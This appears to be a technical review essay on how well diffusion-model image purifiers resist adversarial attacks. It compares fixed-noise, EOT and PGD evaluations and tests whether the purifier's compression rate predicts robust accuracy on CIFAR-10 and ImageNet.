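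The Gaussian model suggests that the reverse noise hides more because it adds more variance to the output. Along a direction in which clean images have variance $s$, the forward noise passes through the whole denoiser and contributes $g^2v$ to the output variance, where $g = s/(s+v)$ is the DDPM gain. The reverse noise contributes $gv$, which is always more. If we estimate the averages of $g$ and $g^2$ from Liu and Wei's compression rates, the reverse noise should cause about 60% of the variance. The same calculation gives a total spread of 3.4 around the average output, close to the 3.28 that they measured. The remaining spread would be about 2.6 if only the forward noise were known, and about 2.2 if only the reverse noise were known. Both are well above the length of a typical attack, so an attacker who knows only one of the two noises is still uncertain where the anchor point will be.

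DDIM is a useful comparison because its only noise is the forward noise. If the forward noise protected images by washing out the perturbation, as Nie and colleagues' account implies, DDPM and DDIM should be about equally robust against an attacker who knows that noise. Liu and colleagues found that DDPM kept almost all of its robustness against such an attacker, while DDIM lost nearly all of its own. This is strong evidence that unpredictability matters, though DDIM's weaker compression also contributes to its low score once the attacker knows all of its noise.

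Liu and Wei ran the other fixed-noise study on the first 1,000 images, also with DDPM at depth 100. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with changing noise, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% under PGD with fixed noise. Clean accuracy was about 86% whether or not they fixed the noise. The two studies attacked nearly the same images and used similar classifiers, so their attack settings are worth comparing.

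| | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 20 | 40 |
| Step size, in pixel levels | 2 | 0.27 |
| Draws per step with EOT | 10 | 15 |
| Noise unknown, one draw per step | 60.25% | 71.9% |
| Noise unknown, EOT | 47.27% | 59.3% |
| Noise known | 16.80% | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei's accuracy is higher in every row, by about 12 points when the attacker doesn't know the noise and 7 when the attacker does. Step size is the most likely cause. With steps of 0.27 levels, a pixel value can move at most 10.7 levels in 40 steps, so it can reach the budget of 8 levels only if most steps go in the same direction, which they often don't when the noise changes.

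The lengths of the perturbations support this. The step settings match the defaults of the attack library that Liu and Wei used, which also starts from random noise by default. If an attack started from uniform noise and every later step went up or down at random, the final perturbation would have a length of about 1.07. Liu and Wei report 1.08 for PGD and 1.19 for PGD with EOT, while the longest perturbation within the budget has a length of 1.74. With one draw per step, their attack apparently did little better than random steps would, so the 71.9% mostly reflects the weakness of the attack. Small steps weaken an attack less when the noise is fixed, because successive gradients then point in similar directions.

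Liu and colleagues' ordinary figure for robust accuracy is also too high. It fell from 47.27% to 41.02% under an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, close to the 41.56% that Du and colleagues found for a similar DDPM purifier. Neither fixed-noise study reports a 200-step attack, so 16.80% and 23.7% are upper limits. Both still indicate real protection, since the undefended classifier scores zero, but a better attack might remove it. About two fifths of the robust accuracy (16.80% out of 41.02%) remains when the attacker learns the noise.

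The results for ImageNet are less certain. Liu and Wei, again using BPDA, found that fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5% on 200 images, at a budget of 4/255 and depth 150. Averaging over draws without fixing the noise lowered it to 59.0%. Du and colleagues attacked a similar ImageNet purifier, also with a ResNet-50 classifier, using exact gradients but without knowing the noise. Under this attack, the classifier got 24% of 100 images right. An attacker who knows the noise should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so 29.5% is probably too high an estimate of the accuracy that remains when the noise is fixed. However, the two set-ups differ, and each study has a sampling error of three or four points.

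### Why averaging over draws leaves a gap

EOT attacks an average of many purifiers, but the defender runs only one. Let $a(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the system labels an image correctly under perturbation $\delta$ and noise $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_\delta a(\delta,\xi)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[a(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the fixed-noise robust accuracy, where the attacker picks a perturbation after seeing the noise. On the right-hand side, the attacker must use one perturbation for all noise draws. EOT approximates the right-hand side. More draws and better gradients can improve the approximation, but if the two sides differ, no improvement to EOT will make it reach the left-hand side.

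Suppose there are two equally likely noise realisations, each making the purifier vulnerable along a different direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. The classifier errs if the perturbation reaches at least 0.8 along the vulnerable direction, and the perturbation's total length can be at most 1. An attacker who knows the noise always succeeds. One who doesn't can aim along one direction and succeed half the time, or split the perturbation equally between the two, which reaches only 0.71 along each and always fails. Knowing the noise therefore raises the best success rate by 50 percentage points, even if gradients are perfect in both cases.

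Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, one designed against one model and used on another. To test this, they designed perturbations under one fixed noise realisation and evaluated them under another. Robust accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, both not far below clean accuracy. They consider this consistent with ordinary evaluations, but 77.4% is over five points above their result for PGD with changing noise. This is probably because PGD with changing noise uses 40 different noise draws during the attack, so it does some averaging even without EOT.

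They also measured the cosine similarity between perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Perturbations designed under two different seeds had an average similarity of 0.08. The EOT perturbation and the one designed for the actual test noise had an average similarity of 0.17. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the vulnerable directions under different noise draws are related, but only weakly.

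These two numbers suggest how far more averaging could go. Suppose that the best directions for any two draws have the same cosine similarity $c$. The average of $n$ such directions then has a similarity with the best direction for a new draw of

$$\frac{c\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt c$ as $n$ grows. With $c = 0.08$ and the 15 draws that Liu and Wei used, the formula gives 0.22, somewhat above the measured 0.17. With unlimited draws it gives 0.29. The ceiling may be higher if some of the random starting noise is still present in the perturbations, because it would lower every measured similarity. But EOT is very unlikely to approach a similarity of 1, however many draws it uses. This fits the experiments in which Li and colleagues doubled the draws without effect, and those in which Liu and colleagues found that both the similarity and the damage grew more slowly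 with each addition.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all purifications makes EOT attacks ineffective, a related problem they call a gradient dilemma. They propose attacking selected vulnerable purifications instead.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the attacker's only difficulty is estimating the average gradient. They limited the noise to 128 possible realisations and gave the attacker all of them, so the attacker could compute the average gradient exactly. A single step along this gradient raised the classifier's loss only moderately, whereas a step designed for one known realisation raised it sharply. They conclude that no direction is effective for all realisations. The experiment supports a conflict between realisations, but a single step on 128 images can't rule out that a longer attack would find a perturbation that works for most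 realisations.

Another approach is to make the test match the attack by averaging the classifier's outputs over many purifications. Du and colleagues scored the same attacked images once with a single purification and once with an average over 50. For the DDPM purifier at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 41.56% to 35.48%, as expected if EOT works best against the averaged system it targets. For attacks limited by Euclidean length, however, it rose from 64.71% to 68.23%, and in a separate trial with 60 images it rose from 54.44% to 56.67%. Du and colleagues explain that averaging makes each image's usual outcome, whether survival or failure, more likely. Averaging also improves the defence in general, raising clean accuracy from 82.55% to 90.79%, so the change in robust accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch between attack and test.

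### The shape of the vulnerable region

To explain how the residual depends on cosine similarity, Liu and Wei propose a simple geometric model. Around a correctly classified image, suppose there is one adversarial direction $u$, of length 1, and that only movement along it matters. The classifier errs if

$$\langle \delta, u\rangle > \gamma, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \|\delta\|\cos\theta > \gamma,$$

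where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and $u$, and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary along $u$. Among perturbations of a given length, the successful ones form a cap on a sphere, centred on $u$. If $\gamma$ is half that length, the cap includes every direction within 60 degrees of $u$. It is a large region, and yet a random direction in 3,072 dimensions will almost never be inside it, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to $u$.

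With the noise fixed, the purifier and classifier together have an adversarial direction that depends on that noise. A perturbation designed for other noise succeeds only if it is inside the cap for the noise used in the test. In this model, if the adversarial directions under different draws are perpendicular, a perturbation of length $r$ can reach the threshold $\gamma$ in at most $(r/\gamma)^2$ of them. Liu and Wei derive the same expression for the number of perpendicular directions that fit inside one cap. The limit is 16 draws when $\gamma = r/4$ and one when $\gamma = 0.8r$. EOT should therefore succeed mostly on images that are already close to the decision boundary.

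Their main test uses the CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier. For each of 1,000 test images they found an adversarial direction with PGD and drew 100 random directions. They then turned the perturbation gradually from each random direction towards the adversarial one:

$$\delta(\alpha) \propto \alpha\, u + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{random}}$$

They kept its length constant while $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. The cap model predicts that all 100 perturbations become adversarial at about the same value of $\alpha$. On average, the share of correct labels fell from 75% to 25% over an interval of only 0.11 in $\alpha$. The share fell more gradually for a small group of images that random noise alone could push across the boundary.

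This is good evidence that random movement perpendicular to $u$ hardly matters, but much weaker evidence that $u$ is the only direction that matters, because a random direction contains very little of any other adversarial direction. Liu and Wei's supplement suggests that other directions do matter. They repeated the gradual turn with a fixed-noise purifier and compared the results with those of PGD and EOT under unknown noise. At equal cosine similarity, the PGD and EOT perturbations did more damage than the mixtures with random directions. Liu and Wei attribute this to nonlinear structure in the decision boundary. Since EOT optimizes perturbations to work across many noise draws, its perturbations may also exploit weaknesses that $u$ alone doesn't capture.

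The model's central prediction is that the residual falls as similarity to the fixed-noise attack rises. Liu and Wei find this pattern, but every attack they ran without knowing the noise has a similarity below about 0.2. The fixed-noise attack itself has a similarity of 1 and a residual of 0 by definition. Only mixtures of that attack with random directions cover the range in between, and someone without the noise couldn't carry them out.

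They suggest that EOT with many more draws might fill the gap, but it would fill only a small part if the ceiling is near 0.3. Giving the attacker partial knowledge of the noise looks more promising. One could reveal only the reverse noise, as Liu and colleagues did, or reveal a blurred copy of all the noise and increase the copy's accuracy in stages. Similarity should then rise from about 0.2 to 1, and one could check whether the residual follows the predicted curve.

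### Whether randomness counts as protection

Liu and Wei use the term *bona fide* robustness only for the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed, and call the rest gradient masking. Liu and colleagues report very similar results but treat randomness as a source of robustness that defenders should strengthen. They agree with Liu and Wei that the purifier removes adversarial perturbations poorly, and they also propose training the denoiser on such perturbations.

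Adding a corrector to the sampler increases randomness. The corrector makes extra moves during denoising, each of which nudges the image along the score and adds fresh noise. With the corrector, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 75.78% to 74.22%.

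The gain of 3.8 points is weak evidence that extra randomness helps. The attack used 20 steps and 10 draws, and a stronger attack had lowered the score of the unmodified DiffPure by 7 points. More noise in the defence makes the gradient harder to estimate with the same number of draws, so part of the gain could disappear under a stronger attack. The corrector should also increase compression, because in the Gaussian model a move of size $h$ along the score multiplies the difference between two inputs by $1 - h/(s+v_t)$ when they share noise. A fixed-noise result for the corrector would have helped to separate the effect of compression from that of randomness, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

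The argument for counting the residual is that a defender can draw the noise after the attacker has submitted an image, from a generator that the attacker can't predict. For one submission, the attacker's chance of success then depends on the right-hand side of the inequality above, and the attacker can't design the perturbation for the noise that will be used. Liu and colleagues describe their fixed-noise setting as realistic if the attacker knows the generator's seed or initial state, but a competent defender would keep both secret.

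The main objection is that nobody knows how much protection remains when the noise is held fixed. An evaluator can only report the best attack found so far, and DiffPure's record shows how far that can be from the best possible attack. Randomness also makes it harder to tell a strong defence from a broken attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore recommends fixing the randomness as a check. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. The guide also warns that a huge number of possible random choices need not make a defence much harder to attack, because a perturbation that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest.

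*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, in both deployment and evaluation. It finds that defences often don't need randomness to be robust, and that randomness can help an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The experiments haven't settled whether "gradient masking" is the right term. It is if some perturbations within the budget fool the system under most draws and EOT fails to find them. If there are none, the attacker's gradients are correct and the problem is hard. The evidence is mixed, since better gradients removed a large part of the residual, but more draws and steps have stopped helping. Under either reading, the fixed-noise figure is the right one for judging compression.

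### Randomized smoothing

For small perturbations, the protection from unknown noise is provable. Suppose that a system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image and then labels it correctly with probability $p$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ without knowing the noise, the probability of a correct label is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

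where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The perturbation only shifts the centre of the noise, and a small shift can't change the probability of any outcome by much. This is true whatever happens to the image afterwards, so it holds for a diffusion purifier followed by a classifier.

Randomized smoothing turns this bound into a certified defence. The defender classifies many noisy copies of the image and reports the most frequent label. The label is certain to stay correct as long as the bound is above one half, which holds for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In practice the defender has to estimate $p$, and Kassis and colleagues note that this takes thousands of samples per image.

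At depth 100, $\sigma$ is about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For an image with $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.39. DiffPure uses only one draw, so it has no certified label, but the bound still applies to its chance of being right. It would label this image correctly at least 87% of the time against a perturbation of length 0.2. In this range, the effect of randomness isn't just masking. For the longest perturbation that 8/255 allows, however, the bound is nearly zero, so it isn't useful for interpreting the experiments above.

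The guarantee doesn't depend on contraction. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the loss can be smooth when averaged over many noise draws without being smooth for any single draw. The purifier for data at +1 and −1 is an extreme example. Under fixed noise it is a step function with a single jump, but the position of the jump depends on the noise. The probability of each label therefore changes gradually with the input, and smoothing can certify the more likely label. A denoiser helps by raising $p$, and it can do so with large or small gains.

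## Does the compression rate predict robust accuracy?

If compression accounts for the protection that remains when the attacker knows the noise, purifiers that compress more should have higher fixed-noise robust accuracy. Liu and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10 with 15 purifiers, made by running three samplers (DDPM, DDIM and reverse-only) at depths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 150. All 15 used the same trained diffusion network and classifier (WideResNet-28-10), and were tested on the same 1,000 images with the same PGD attack at 8/255. When robust accuracy is plotted against compression rate, the 15 results lie close to a single S-shaped curve, regardless of sampler.

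### One curve for three samplers

The table gives eleven of the 15 settings, plus four deeper ones from the first version of the paper.

| Sampler | Depth | Compression rate | Fixed-noise robust accuracy | Curve fitted to DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 35.1% |
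| DDPM | 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| DDPM | 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 41.9% |
| Reverse-only | 10 | 0.461 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Reverse-only | 20 | 0.355 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Reverse-only | 50 | 0.248 | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| Reverse-only | 100 | 0.195 | 34.9% | 37.6% |
| Reverse-only | 150 | 0.177 | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| Reverse-only | 200 | 0.174 | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| Reverse-only | 300 | 0.200 | 42.6% | 35.5% |
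| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 15.6% | 20.9% |

Liu and Wei fitted their curve to all the samplers together. A harder test is to fit it to one sampler and see whether it works for the others. The last column does this with a logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve, fitted only to the DDPM results at depths of 10, 50, 100 and 150:

$$R(\mathrm{CR}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,17.92\,\mathrm{CR}\,-\,2.987}}$$

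Of the seven reverse-only and DDIM settings up to depth 150, six come within three percentage points of this curve. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is between 1 and 1.6 points wherever accuracy is above 10%. So the relation carries over well from one sampler to another.

Reverse-only sampling at depth 300 deviates most from the curve, with robust accuracy 7 points above it. Liu and Wei noticed that this setting exceeded their own fit and suggested two reasons: a fall in clean accuracy and inaccurate attack gradients. A fall in clean accuracy should lower robust accuracy, so it can't explain a result above the curve. Inaccurate gradients could explain it, because they weaken the attack.

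They also report that their curve, extended to a compression rate of zero, gives roughly the right clean accuracy. This is expected, because a purifier with zero gain would always output the anchor point, and no attack could then change the label. But the lowest measured rate is 0.174, so the extrapolation is long. The logistic function above reaches 95% at zero. A version with a ceiling of 86%, the clean accuracy of DDPM at depth 100, fits the same four settings nearly as well and reaches 83%. The data don't determine the curve's value at zero well enough for this to count as a separate confirmation.

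### Why there should be a curve

Liu and Wei explain the relation using the smallest perturbation of each image's anchor point that would make the classifier err. Let $m_i$ be the size of this perturbation for image $i$, measured, like the attack budget, by the largest change to any pixel value. If the classifier already mislabels the anchor point, $m_i = 0$.

1. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ perturbs the input.
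2. The purifier shrinks the perturbation, so the classifier in effect faces a budget of only $\mathrm{CR}\cdot\epsilon$ around the anchor point.
3. The label survives if $m_i$ is larger than this scaled budget.

Robust accuracy is then the share of images that pass the third step:

$$R \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : m_i > \mathrm{CR}\cdot\epsilon\,\}$$

For DDPM at depth 100, the scaled budget is 8/255 × 0.231, or 1.85/255. An image with a threshold of 3/255 would be misclassified under the full budget of 8/255, but not with the purifier in place. An image with a threshold of 1/255 would be misclassified with or without the purifier.

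On this account, the curve is the distribution of thresholds. It is steep where many images have similar thresholds and flat where few do. The fitted function passes 50% at a rate of 0.167, which would put the median threshold at about 1.3 levels. The logistic shape isn't special, and a classifier with different thresholds should have a different curve.

The account also makes predictions without any fitting. In the first version of the paper, Liu and Wei attacked the classifier alone, around the clean images, with budgets scaled down by the measured compression rates. The resulting curve covered about the same range as the purifiers' curve but had a somewhat different shape. They suspected that the regions around anchor points differ from those around the clean images, so the revised paper makes its predictions from the anchor points.

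| Sampler at depth 100 | Scaled budget, in levels | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.85 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 1.56 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 2.25 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

These predictions are better evidence than the fitted curve because they don't use the measured robust accuracies. They could have been wrong by 50 points, but they rank the samplers correctly, and the largest error is 6 points.

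The errors aren't just sampling noise, though. The prediction for reverse-only sampling is about four standard errors too high, and the true excess may be larger because the measured accuracies are only upper limits. They come from an attack through a hundred denoising steps, which is much harder to carry out well than an attack on the classifier alone. The predictions rely on the easier attack, so they are probably accurate for the scaled budget. Liu and colleagues measured 16.80% for DDPM at the same depth with a similar classifier, 9 points below the prediction of 26.0%. They trained their own classifier, so its thresholds may differ too, but some of the agreement in the table could come from Liu and Wei's small attack steps.

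The predicted and measured totals could also match even if the account were wrong about which images survive. Each image has its own threshold, so the account predicts which images should survive as well as how many. If the predicted 26.0% and the measured 23.7% were unrelated sets of images, they would share about 6% of all images, compared with nearly 24% if the account were right about every image. Counting the overlap would be a much stricter test than comparing the totals, and it would need no new attacks. The test should also use each image's own compression rate. The rates at depth 100 have a standard deviation of 0.046 around their average of 0.231, so the scaled budget might be 1.5 levels for one image and 2.2 for another.

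### How an average can predict a worst case

The second step of the argument looks wrong, because the compression rate of 0.231 describes random perturbations. Successful attacks on DDPM kept 0.989 of their length after denoising. If the prediction had used 0.989 instead of 0.231, the scaled budget would have been 7.9 levels and the predicted accuracy close to zero.

The gain along successful attacks doesn't rank the samplers correctly by robustness. Liu and Wei measured a gain of 0.989 for DDPM, 0.864 for reverse-only sampling and 0.815 for DDIM. DDIM's gain is the lowest, which should make it the most robust of the three, but it is the least robust.

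A linear approximation suggests why the average does better. Let $h$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the anchor point. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input reaches the classifier as $J_\xi\delta$ and changes the loss by

$$h^\top J_\xi\,\delta = (J_\xi^\top h)^\top\delta.$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon\,\|J_\xi^\top h\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An attacker who could perturb the anchor point directly, with no purifier in the way, would manage $\epsilon\,\|h\|_1$. The purifier therefore weakens the best attack by the factor

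$$\rho = \frac{\|J_\xi^\top h\|_1}{\|h\|_1}.$$

The factor $\rho$ depends on how the Jacobian changes the classifier's gradient $h$, not on the length of the perturbation that comes out of the purifier. Suppose $h$ behaves like a random direction, with no particular relation to the directions that the purifier preserves. The squared length of $J_\xi^\top h$ is then on average $\|J_\xi\|_F^2/d$ times that of $h$, and the square root of this ratio is the compression rate. If the entries of $h$ and $J_\xi^\top h$ are also about equally spread out over the pixels, $\rho$ is close to the compression rate.

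A purifier that preserves 164 directions perfectly and erases the other 2,908 has a compression rate of 0.231. An attacker can keep a perturbation intact by confining it to the 164 preserved directions. But a random $h$ has only 0.231 of its length in those directions, so the intact perturbation increases the loss only 0.231 times as fast as a perturbation along $h$ would.

The account multiplies a budget on the largest pixel change by a ratio of Euclidean lengths, and the same argument addresses this mismatch of norms. Using the ratio of largest changes instead, which is probably near 0.5 for random noise, would give a scaled budget of about 4 levels and a far worse prediction. The Euclidean rate works if it happens to be close to $\rho$, which depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels before and after it passes back through the purifier.

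So the average applies to a worst-case attack if the classifier's gradient is random relative to the directions the purifier preserves. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because a classifier has to respond to the differences between real images, which a good denoiser preserves. If the gradient leans towards the preserved directions, $\rho$ is larger than the compression rate and the predictions are too high, as they were for DDPM and reverse-only sampling. Judging by the slope of the fitted curve, $\rho$ would have to be only 3% above the compression rate to account for the DDPM error and 7% above it to account for the reverse-only error.

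An experimenter could measure $\rho$ directly with a single backward pass through the purifier, which gives $J_\xi^\top h$ and takes about as much compute as one step of PGD. This would require gradients, which measuring the compression rate does not, but it would show whether the rate predicts robustness for the reason given here.

### Purifiers with nearly equal compression

If robust accuracy depended only on the compression rate, any two purifiers with the same rate would have the same robust accuracy. A few of the settings have rates close enough to test this.

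DDIM at depth 100 has a compression rate of 0.281 and a robust accuracy of 10.9%, while DDPM at depth 50 has a rate of 0.299 and an accuracy of 8.6%. DDIM compresses slightly more and is slightly more robust, and the gap of 2.3 points is close to the 2.9 that the DDPM curve implies. Unlike DDIM, DDPM adds fresh noise at every denoising step, and it goes only half as deep, so their agreement is good evidence for the hypothesis.

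Reverse-only sampling at depth 100 (0.195, 34.9%) and DDPM at depth 150 (0.201, 35.3%) agree as well, to within sampling error.

The compression rate incorrectly predicts which of DDIM at depth 150 and reverse-only sampling at depth 50 is more robust. Their rates are 0.241 and 0.248, so DDIM's robust accuracy should be about 2 points higher. It is 2.9 points lower, at 15.6% against 18.5%. If the two results came from separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of their difference would be 1.7 points. They come from the same images, which usually makes the standard error smaller, so the gap of about 5 points between the predicted and measured differences is probably real.

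The two purifiers have similar averages but may differ in how strongly they shrink the directions to which the classifier is sensitive. This is a more likely explanation for the whole reversal than a loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does fall with depth, and an image whose anchor is already mislabelled counts as a failure whatever the attacker does. But to account for the whole reversal, DDIM at depth 150 would need to have lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy, which is implausible when DDPM at depth 100 still has 86%.

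The gap is wider when depth 300 is included. Reverse-only sampling at that depth and DDPM at depth 150 have nearly the same compression rate (0.200 and 0.201), but their robust accuracies are 42.6% and 35.3%. If weak gradients explain this difference, it is due more to the attack than to the purifiers.

Overall, the compression rate reliably separates good purifiers from bad ones, but two purifiers with equal rates can differ by around five points of robust accuracy. Near a rate of 0.2, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about four points on the curve, so the rate is not a reliable way to choose between purifiers whose rates differ by less than 0.01.

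### The influence of depth

Up to about depth 200, increasing the depth lowers each sampler's compression rate and raises its robust accuracy, so anything else that changes steadily with depth will also appear to predict robustness. Over the eleven settings up to depth 150, depth alone has a rank correlation of 0.85 with robust accuracy, compared with −0.98 for the compression rate. The change in CLIP distance, which is not a plausible cause of robustness, has a correlation of about −0.9 over ten of the same settings.

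Depth also affects the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023), a paper on attacking diffusion purifiers, varied the depth on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier and the same budget. Clean accuracy fell as depth grew, and robust accuracy was highest at a moderate depth. The paper attributes the weakness of shallow purifiers to the fact that attackers can compute gradients more easily through a short chain of denoising steps. If that explanation is right, part of the rise in measured robust accuracy between depth 10 and depth 150 could come from weaker attacks rather than from compression.

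Comparing samplers at the same depth removes most of this problem, because the attacker then differentiates through equally many denoising steps. The table allows ten such comparisons, one each at depths 10, 50, 200 and 300, and three each at depths 100 and 150. In nine of the ten, the sampler with the lower compression rate has the higher robust accuracy. The exception is at depth 300, where reverse-only sampling has both the higher rate (0.200 against 0.185) and the higher accuracy (42.6% against 40.2%), possibly because of the inaccurate gradients that Liu and Wei suspect there. Some of the differences are large. At depth 100, accuracy rises from 10.9% to 23.7% to 34.9% as the rate falls from 0.281 to 0.231 to 0.195. This is the strongest evidence in the data that depth isn't producing the whole relation. Liu and colleagues found the same order for two of the samplers. Against an attacker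 who knew the noise, DDIM lost nearly all its robustness and DDPM kept some.

Reverse-only sampling offers another check because its compression rate rises again beyond depth 200, from 0.174 to 0.200 at depth 300. Over the same range, robust accuracy fell from 46.5% to 42.6%. The compression hypothesis predicts a fall, whereas better hiding from the attacker would have raised robust accuracy. However, the curve implies a drop of 11 points, and the measured drop was 4. Clean accuracy also fell over this range, so robust accuracy would have dropped somewhat even without a change in compression.

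A curve that predicts robust accuracy from the compression rate alone can't account for changes in clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues kept the depth at 100 and made the DDPM sampler skip steps. With only five denoising steps, clean accuracy dropped from 85.94% to 49.51%, and robust accuracy against an attacker without access to the noise dropped from 47.27% to 21.78%. Whatever such a purifier does to perturbations, it can't protect an image if the classifier gets its anchor point wrong. The threshold account handles these images correctly by setting $m_i$ to zero.

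### ImageNet

The predictions look much worse on ImageNet. For DDPM, Liu and Wei predict a robust accuracy of 42.2% from the anchor points. Under their fixed-noise attack, with a budget of 4/255 and depth 150, robust accuracy was 29.5%. Taken at face value, the prediction is almost 13 points too high.

The two numbers don't seem to come from the same experiment. Clean accuracy is 73.6% alongside the prediction but 68.5% in the fixed-noise attack. The latter varied by less than a point across repeated runs, so random noise is unlikely to explain the five-point difference. The classifier scored 74.5% on the 200 test images without a purifier, so purification would have lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the first case and six in the second. A different set of images or a different purifier setting could explain this.

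The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole error. Even if all 5.1 points of extra clean accuracy came from images that were also classified correctly under attack, removing them would lower the prediction only to 37.1%, which is 7.6 points above the measurement. The measurement used only 200 images, so its standard error is about 3 points.

Liu and Wei used BPDA, a weak attack, on ImageNet. A stronger attack would probably lower the 29.5% robust accuracy and widen the gap between it and the prediction.

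Results from other teams also suggest that a fixed-noise accuracy of 42.2% would be surprisingly high. Liu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet purifier at the same budget, with full gradients but without knowing the noise. Robust accuracy was 46.92% with 20 steps and 10 noise draws, and 35.31% with 200 steps and 20 draws. They trained their own diffusion model and used a larger classifier, ResNet-101, with a clean accuracy of 80.31% after purification. Du and colleagues, whose set-up was closer to Liu and Wei's, measured a robust accuracy of 24%, also without knowing the noise. An attacker who knows the noise should do at least as well in both cases.

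The prediction therefore probably overestimates robustness on ImageNet, but we can't tell by how much from the available numbers. If so, a possible cause is that the classifier's gradient lies disproportionately in the directions the denoiser preserves. A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 values, and much of what a random perturbation changes is fine grain that no photograph contains. A denoiser can remove nearly all of this grain, which lowers the average rate, but the gradient may lie mostly in other directions. Measuring $\rho$ on a few dozen images would test this explanation without a full attack.

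### Other classifiers and other purifiers

All the CIFAR-10 results come from one classifier, and the curve can't be the same for every classifier. Liu and colleagues put the same DDIM purifier in front of several networks and attacked each combination without knowing the noise. Robust accuracy was 43.16% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 31.74% with another network. After they fine-tuned the purifier on adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy ranged from 35.06% with VGG-16, an older design, to 47.85% with the WideResNet used to guide the fine-tuning. The compression rate depends only on the purifier, but with each version of the purifier, robust accuracy differed by more than 11 points between classifiers.

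This is consistent with the threshold account, under which classifiers should have different thresholds. But it means that a compression rate can't be converted into a robust accuracy without first attacking the classifier at the anchor points. The curve is also specific to one attack. Liu and colleagues used the same published DDPM network at the same depth, so their compression rate should be close to 0.231, but on the curve their fixed-noise accuracy of 16.80% corresponds to a rate of 0.256.

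Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a second classifier, or tried it on latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code of the image, or flow models, which learn a continuous path from noise to images. Liu and Wei cite purifiers based on flow models and on CLIP's internal features but leave latent and flow models to future work. The closest work on flow models is *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026), which searches for perturbations to which the model responds strongly, within rectangles covering 2% to 15% of the image, and uses them as a penalty in training. However, it studies image restoration, so it has no classifier whose robust accuracy could be compared with the gain.

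*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a different kind of purifier, a deterministic one, that could be used to test the curve. Its evaluation fixes the random seed for both the attack and the defence. Robust accuracy was 69.08% under a 20-step BPDA attack, well above any setting in the table. If the classifier and budget were those of Liu and Wei, that accuracy would correspond to a compression rate of about 0.12 on the curve. A measured rate far above that would mean either that the curve fails for this purifier or that BPDA greatly overstates its robustness, and an attack with full gradients could show which.

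## Perturbations that survive compression

DDPM at depth 100 shrinks a random perturbation to 0.231 of its length, yet an attacker who knows the noise used in purification can still cut accuracy from about 86% to 23.7%. Attacks can succeed despite strong average compression because the purifier shrinks perturbations in some directions far less than in others, and the attacker can choose the direction.

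### Directions that the purifier preserves

Liu and Wei use the Jacobian of the score to separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions. An eigenvalue that is large in absolute terms marks a direction as off-manifold, because the density falls away steeply there. An eigenvalue near zero marks it as on-manifold. If the eigenvalue is $-\mu$, one denoising step with fixed noise multiplies a difference between two inputs by

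$$\kappa_t\,\big(1-(1-\alpha_t)\,\mu\big).$$

For on-manifold directions, $\mu$ is close to zero, so only the factor $\kappa_t$ remains. Over the whole run, these factors cancel the shrinkage from the noising stage, so to this approximation an on-manifold perturbation reaches the classifier with its original length.

Liu and Wei tracked a random perturbation through a real purifier. Its compression rate per step rose from the off-manifold value towards the on-manifold value, as it had in their Gaussian simulation. They calculated the off-manifold value from the divergence of the noise predictor. An attacker can avoid the early shrinkage by starting with a perturbation that is already on-manifold.

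Liu and Wei call a direction on-manifold when the score hardly contracts it, so the claim that purification preserves on-manifold perturbations is partly true by definition. The empirical question is whether these are also the directions in which natural images differ.

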